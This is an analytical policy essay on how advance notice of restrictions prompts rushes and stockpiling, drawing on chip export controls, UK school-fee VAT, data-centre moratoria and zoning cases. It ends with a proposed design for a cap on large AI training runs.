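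Short notice can also leave goods stranded. BIS often protects shipments that have already left. When it added companies to the Entity List in March 2023, goods on their way to a port on 28 March could go ahead without a new licence if the exporter completed the shipment by 27 April, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions May Be Imposed for Human Rights Violations*. The 2026 rule has a similar 30-day clause. Neither provision covers goods still in a warehouse or factory. This can be expensive for suppliers, as it was for Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies in 2025.

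A supplier that has suffered such a loss may build less stock for a market that could close at any time. This would leave fewer chips to buy in a future rush, but the supplier would also lose ordinary sales if no restriction came.

Exporters also need time to work out what a rule requires. Under the 2026 rule, they have to consider whether a foreign data centre will serve companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule took effect three days after its text was filed. A cautious exporter will stop deliveries until it has checked its customers, so short notice can temporarily block trade that the rule allows.

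Companies may also trust official guidance less. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover the supply of cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Operators could reasonably build data centres for Chinese customers on that basis. The 2026 rule restricts such services, and it also makes claims that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Operators may therefore be unsure whether even the business they did before the rule was legal.

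Foreign buyers can respond by avoiding American products. A commenter on the 2007 proposal warned BIS that foreign companies might make a greater effort to "design out" American goods. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of American business leaders. Long notice wouldn't remove this motive, because even an expected ban gives buyers a reason to develop substitutes. But frequent surprises make it riskier to depend on American suppliers, even for products that are still legal.

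### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave exporters much more time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule would have imposed worldwide licensing on chips and controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

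The four months before May gave companies time to prepare but also gave opponents time to organise. Technology companies and allied governments protested before the new Trump administration dropped the rule in May. A long notice period can therefore help opponents defeat a restriction, though the change of president probably mattered more here than the length of notice.

Foreign buyers who expected the rule to limit their supply had a reason to buy chips before 15 May. If the rule never took effect, they would lose only the cost of holding the chips until they needed them. At a holding cost of 40% of the price per year, buying six months' supply at once adds an average of about 10% to the price, because the average chip is held for three months. The modest cost of insuring against a shortage helps explain why companies respond to restrictions that may never apply.

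Nvidia's accounts show no sign of a worldwide rush. Its revenue from customers outside China grew by 9% in February to April 2025, compared with 17% in the previous quarter and 24% in the next. If buyers had hurried to beat the May deadline, growth should have been faster beforehand and slower afterwards. But extra purchases in a few countries might not be visible in these figures, because they include American customers, who had little reason to rush, and because Nvidia's output was limited.

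A better-documented case is the memory maker CXMT, which stocked up on chipmaking tools in 2024 for an Entity List listing that never came.

The unenforced rule also made later policy harder to interpret. BIS had promised a replacement but did not formally withdraw the old rule until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during the 18 months in between whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

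## Cut-off dates, existing stock and gradual tightening

Advance notice does little harm if people gain nothing by acting early. A government can therefore give long notice if it removes that gain. It can set the cut-off date no later than the announcement, apply the rule to what people already own, or tighten the rule so slowly that stockpiling isn't worthwhile.

### British school fees

On 29 July 2024 the British government announced that it would charge 20% value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, on private school fees from 1 January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Private schooling in UK will become VATable* (2024). VAT law can treat a sale as taking place when the buyer pays in advance, so parents could have avoided the tax by paying future fees before January.

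Prepaying fees is cheaper than storing chips because a prepaid fee doesn't lose value, so the only holding cost is interest. At 5% interest a year, the buyer's formula gives 0.2/0.05 = 4, so a parent with enough cash would have gained by paying up to four years' fees at once.

The government prevented this with a rule against forestalling, which means completing a transaction early to escape a coming tax. The rule covered payments for terms starting in January 2025 or later that schools received between 29 July and 30 October 2024, when the legislation took effect. Mitchells Roberton's *How does VAT work?* explains that the law treated such a payment as made on 1 January or the first day of the term, whichever was later. Parents who paid early therefore owed the same tax as everyone else. Tax Adviser's *Private school fees* calls this reasonable, since parents who could afford a lump sum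 would otherwise have had a big advantage.

Schools still had five months to prepare for the tax. The government could give them that time because the cut-off date for payments was separate from the tax's start date.

The rule did not settle how payments made before the announcement would be treated. Labour had promised the tax before it won the election on 4 July 2024, so parents had a credible warning. Moore UK reported that earlier payments might stay exempt but that the tax authority would examine them carefully. An earlier cut-off date would have caught parents who acted on Labour's promise, but also those who had paid in advance for ordinary reasons.

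### The rush for tax breaks in Arizona

Arizona let data-centre developers keep applying for a tax exemption for three weeks after a pause was announced, and a rush followed. Since 2013 the state had exempted qualifying developers from sales tax on equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026) reported that Republican leaders had announced a budget deal on 9 June that included a three-year pause on new exemptions. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the budget that weekend, and developers could apply until 30 June.

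The state received 113 applications between 15 and 30 June, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years or so, according to Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026). That is roughly 270 times the earlier average rate. The rate had probably already risen as the industry grew, but ordinary growth can't explain a jump of that size.

KPMG (2026) notes that the pause applied "retroactively" from 30 June. The wording couldn't prevent a rush because developers knew the date two weeks ahead. If lawmakers had set the cut-off at 9 June, all 113 applications would have been too late.

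The rush probably added far fewer data centres than applications. Developers in larger counties get the tax break only if they invest $50 million within five years, and an application doesn't commit them to that. Russell Smoldon, an industry lobbyist, guessed that close to half the applications came from existing facilities and most of the others from landowners without tenants or firm plans. KJZZ (2026) reports that, according to the state agency, most applications came from facilities that were already approved or expanding.

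The state had approved 83 of the first 123 applications. At that rate it would approve about 76 of the new ones. Focal News' *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026) says the state approved 107, but its headline gives the same number for applications received, so the figure is unreliable.

### Building permits and pending rules

A coming change in land-use rules can cause a similar rush if developers keep the right to build under the old rules once they have applied for or received a permit. Lawyers call this a vested right.

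In July 1968 the Boron Oil Company applied to build a petrol station in Beaver, Pennsylvania. The borough had spent about two years preparing zoning rules that would forbid one on the site. It had published the draft a week earlier and advertised a meeting to discuss it. The borough refused the permit, even though it didn't adopt the rules until January 1969.

In *Boron Oil Co. v. Kimple* (1971), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a borough's refusal to give Boron a building permit. It relied on the pending ordinance doctrine, which lets a municipality refuse a permit for a use that a proposed rule would forbid. Boron argued that the doctrine should apply only once the borough council was formally considering the rules. The court disagreed because it did not want to encourage a "race to the courthouse steps", in which owners could secure a use the rules would forbid by applying after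 the plan became public but before it reached the council.

The decision was hard on Boron, which had committed to buying the land three months before the draft became public. To limit such harm, the court required municipalities to act in good faith and proceed with "reasonable dispatch". They may not keep a rule pending just to stop development.

Pennsylvania's courts have since narrowed the doctrine. National Law Review's *Commonwealth Court Restricts the Pending Ordinance Doctrine* describes a ruling that a municipality couldn't use it to refuse a "land development" application for a warehouse. A large data centre would probably count as land development too, so its developer could still gain by applying before new rules took effect.

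Some American counties used similar powers to prevent a rush before data-centre moratoria in 2026. On 7 July, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, froze new data-centre applications while staff drafted a one-year moratorium. According to Commercial Observer's *Palm Beach County Pauses Data Center Applications*, they relied on "zoning in progress", a doctrine that lets local governments suspend proposals while they consider new rules. WLRN's *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data* (2026) reports that they adopted the moratorium on 27 August. Developers therefore had 51 days' notice of the moratorium but could not file new applications in that time.

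In June, Montgomery County, Maryland, similarly used an executive order to pause new permit applications for six months while the county council worked on a bill for an 18-month pause, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

If a North Carolina city announces a moratorium in advance, developers have a reason to complete their applications before it starts. The UNC School of Government explains that a developer who does so may choose the old rules when officials resume work on the application. Charlotte's 150-day pause also exempts projects with valid building permits and completed applications, according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026).

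Prince William County, Virginia, took longer to end automatic approvals for data centres. It began the process on 3 March 2026 and voted for the change on 22 September, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. In *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026), the law firm Venable advised developers to "act now" to protect their rights.

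The county's draft exempted only projects that already had vested rights under state law, which usually require an official approval and substantial spending. This rule discourages speculative applications like many of those in Arizona, but developers who rush may spend a lot of money to qualify.

Exemptions may be one reason local bans have stopped little construction so far. By October 2026, nearly 500 American communities had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). When the count was just over 300, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Another likely reason is that many of these communities had no large projects to stop.

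### Rules for existing stock

A cut-off date is less useful if people have already built up large stocks, or if officials can't tell when someone acquired a good. A government can instead apply the rule to everything people hold.

A restriction can make stockpiling unprofitable without banning existing stock at once. Suppose a chip costs 1 today, its legal substitute will cost 1.6 after the restriction, and both last three years. If owners can use old chips only for a limited time after the restriction starts, a stockpiled chip is cheaper per year of use than the substitute only if that time is more than 3/1.6 years, or about 1.9 years. A one-year exemption would therefore remove the gain, even before counting holding costs.

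If the substitute costs five times as much, as Nvidia's B300 servers roughly did in China in November 2026, seven months of use justifies buying early. That month's US rule on overseas data centres had a transition period of only 90 days. Owners who can sell their chips abroad when an exemption ends have more reason to buy early.

To enforce a limit on use, officials need to know who has which chips. They could require owners to register chips and forbid data centres to run unregistered ones. But if registration brings only duties, owners have a reason to hide their chips. Exempting registered chips from the restriction would give owners a reason to register, but also a reason to buy more before registration closes. An exemption should therefore cover only chips bought before the announcement, with invoices as proof.

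The US government could enforce such rules in American data centres and, with its allies' help, in allied countries. It can't inspect warehouses in China. It could restrict repairs and software updates for chips already there, but owners may find other ways to keep them running.

An exemption can also end when the owner changes the product, as it does for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, set a similar condition when it ended automatic approvals for them in March 2025. *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations* (Janney, 2025) reports that the county exempted the 24 applications submitted by 12 February, the date of its public hearing. To keep the exemption, developers had to pursue their applications "diligently" and couldn't modify them substantially. A motion to move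 the cut-off date to 18 March, the day of the vote, failed.

An exemption that ends when an old AI system is changed discourages improvements. A company might keep selling the system with known faults rather than fix them and lose the exemption. The rule should therefore allow safety and security repairs.

In September 2026, Loudoun County's board considered adding an expiry date to 23 exempt projects, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data*. The board postponed the vote to get legal advice, and industry supporters warned of lawsuits. The county would have had a stronger case if it had set the expiry date in 2025, because developers would have known about it before spending more money.

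### Small steps and a large last step

Tightening restrictions in small steps reduces how much it is worth stockpiling. If holding stock costs 40% a year, a restriction that is certain to take effect and adds 60% to a buyer's costs justifies stockpiling 1.5 years' supply, while one that adds only 20% justifies half a year's.

A government could therefore replace one step of 60% with three steps of 20%. But buyers may foresee the whole series, so the time between steps matters too. A buyer who waits until just before the second step pays 20% more but avoids the cost of holding chips until then. With holding costs of 40% a year, waiting is cheaper only if the steps are more than six months apart. If they are three months apart, the buyer would do best to buy all 1.5 years' supply before the first step.

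The table assumes that holding costs stay at 40% of the original price and that suppliers can meet all demand:

| Schedule | Years of stock before each step |
|---|---|
| One step of 60% | 1.5 |
| Three steps of 20%, three months apart | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| Three steps of 20%, one year apart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| One step of 150% | 3.75 |
| Steps of 20%, 20% and 110%, one year apart | 0.5, 0.5, 2.75 |

In the last case, the buyer gains nothing by building the large stock two years ahead, so it waits until just before the final step, when the price is 1.4, and buys 2.75 years' supply to avoid paying 2.5. It will start sooner if it expects suppliers to run out or doesn't know the date of the final step. Gradual tightening therefore does little to prevent stockpiling if it ends in a near-total ban.

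If a government tightens continuously, stockpiling doesn't pay as long as costs rise by less than 40% of the original price a year. But at that limit, costs take 1.5 years to rise by 60%, which is as long as the stockpile would have lasted if the whole increase had come at once. If buyers foresee everything, gradual tightening avoids a rush but doesn't make the full restriction affect them any sooner. It does give officials time to correct mistakes.

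American truck standards are a partial precedent for gradual tightening. The 2007 standard applied its limit on nitrogen oxides to half of new engines from 2007 and to all of them from 2010. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found a rush before the first step, while Freeman and colleagues found none before the second. However, the costly filters that came with the first step and the recession before the second could also explain the difference.

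Loudoun County has also tightened its rules in stages, although it didn't publish a full schedule at the start. After ending automatic approvals, it began work in September 2025 on rules for noise, building heights and power supply, which are due in 2027, according to W.Media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. On 17 November 2026 the board also paused new applications. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) reports a 10-month pause, while *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) reports 12 months. Developers could see that more restrictions were coming, which gave them a reason to seek approval beforehand.

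### Fairness, investment and time to comply

People object to retroactive rules because they can punish someone for relying on the law as it stood. This objection is strong when the cut-off date falls before the announcement, but much weaker when it falls on the day of the announcement, since anyone who acts later knows the rule is coming.

WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes several lawsuits against data-centre moratoria. In North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned data centre because Chatham County had confirmed in a permit that the project was allowed. In Texas, a developer sued Hill County for $100 million. The county withdrew its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. Texas counties generally lack zoning powers, so the Hill County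 case is weak evidence about moratoria elsewhere.

To protect people who have already spent money on a project, a government can exempt it from a new restriction. WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits and document their spending in case a moratorium comes. An exemption should count only spending from before the restriction was announced, because counting later spending gives developers a reason to spend quickly.

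A cut-off date on the day of the announcement can also stop activity that the final rule allows. On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts. Instead of signing it, the governor issued an order on 14 July that paused environmental permits only for those above 50 megawatts. If the bill had frozen projects from the day it passed, the developer of a 30-megawatt data centre would have lost 40 days, even though the final order did not cover the project. But a developer who rushed such a project to escape the bill would also have done so unnecessarily.

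Uncertainty can also discourage investment. Caleb Kershner, a Loudoun County supervisor, called the 2025 changes "Loudoun County Zoning roulette" and said they would make companies hesitant to do business there. The county has a lot to lose, since data centres provide 38% of its general fund revenue. Investors can plan more easily for an exemption that ends on a known date than for one that officials may withdraw later.

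Companies also need time to comply safely. An AI developer may need months to set up new tests or record how it uses its chips. A government can announce a restriction today, apply it to everything bought or built from now on, and still give companies six months to meet the detailed requirements.

### Goods, releases and training runs

These designs suit different activities:

| Activity | Why people hurry | Suitable design | Main weakness |
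|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting chips or memory | Buyers can keep using their stock | Stop new shipments on the day of the announcement | Does not reach stock already abroad |
| Releasing a model | Existing models are exempt | Require old and new models to comply by the same date | Updating old models may be expensive or impossible |
| Training a model | The developer keeps the finished model | Count all compute used from the day of the announcement | Requires reliable records |

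For exported goods, the cut-off date has to depend on something that buyers can't arrange quickly. The May 2020 rule on Huawei did this by requiring TSMC to have started making a chip by the day of the announcement, but the December 2024 memory control did not. If exporters had been required to comply from 2 December, with an exception only for goods already on their way, Samsung could not legally have sent China most of the 7 million stacks it reportedly shipped that month.

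A single compliance date for old and new models removes the gain from releasing early. A regulator could accept incomplete records for older models, as the EU does, but still require the same safety tests as for new ones.

Gradual tightening suits goods better than training runs. A buyer must pay for each extra chip it stores, while a developer can copy and use a finished model at little cost. If a government lowers a cap on training runs in steps, developers have a reason to finish a run at the current cap before each reduction.

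### A cap on large training runs

Suppose a government announces a cap on training runs of 3 × 10^26 operations, with 180 days' notice and an exemption for models finished in that time. A developer running 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations before the cap took effect, enough to train an exempt model with twice the permitted compute.

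The following design would remove most of that gain:

| Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| The cap applies from the day of the announcement and counts compute already used | Developers may lose money on unfinished runs |
| A run already above the cap stops within seven days | Some models remain unfinished |
| Developers have 180 days to set up full records and outside audits | Early checks rely on basic logs, so some cheating may go unnoticed |
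| Compute counts across all sites and later training of the same model | Companies have more to record, and some harmless updates are no longer possible |
| Models finished earlier may stay in use but must pass the new safety tests within a year | Risky models may remain in use for up to a year |
| The cap stays at one level for two years | The government can't begin with a looser cap and tighten it |
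| The cap lapses after 180 days unless the legislature approves it | Developers may lobby for delay and prepare to resume |

Suppose a developer has used 2 × 10^26 operations by the day of the announcement and had planned to use 5 × 10^26. It can use 1 × 10^26 more. Adding chips would let it finish sooner but not train a larger model. If the cap instead exempted runs that had already started, developers could start many small runs and expand them later.

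The rule on combining compute is meant to stop an AI developer from staying under a threshold by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones. Palm Beach County has a similar rule for power use. Officials add up the use of a whole site because, according to WLRN, the county wanted to stop developers from splitting projects to stay below 50 megawatts.

The automatic end date follows the Pennsylvania court's requirement of reasonable dispatch. It protects developers from a temporary cap that lasts for years without a vote. But developers who expect the legislature to reject the cap will keep chips and data ready for the day it ends.

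A developer that hears about the cap before the announcement can still hurry to finish a larger model. The government could bring that model under the cap by moving the cut-off date back 30 days, but this would also affect developers that had heard nothing and trained their models legally. The design instead allows some models to escape the cap but requires them to pass the safety tests within a year.
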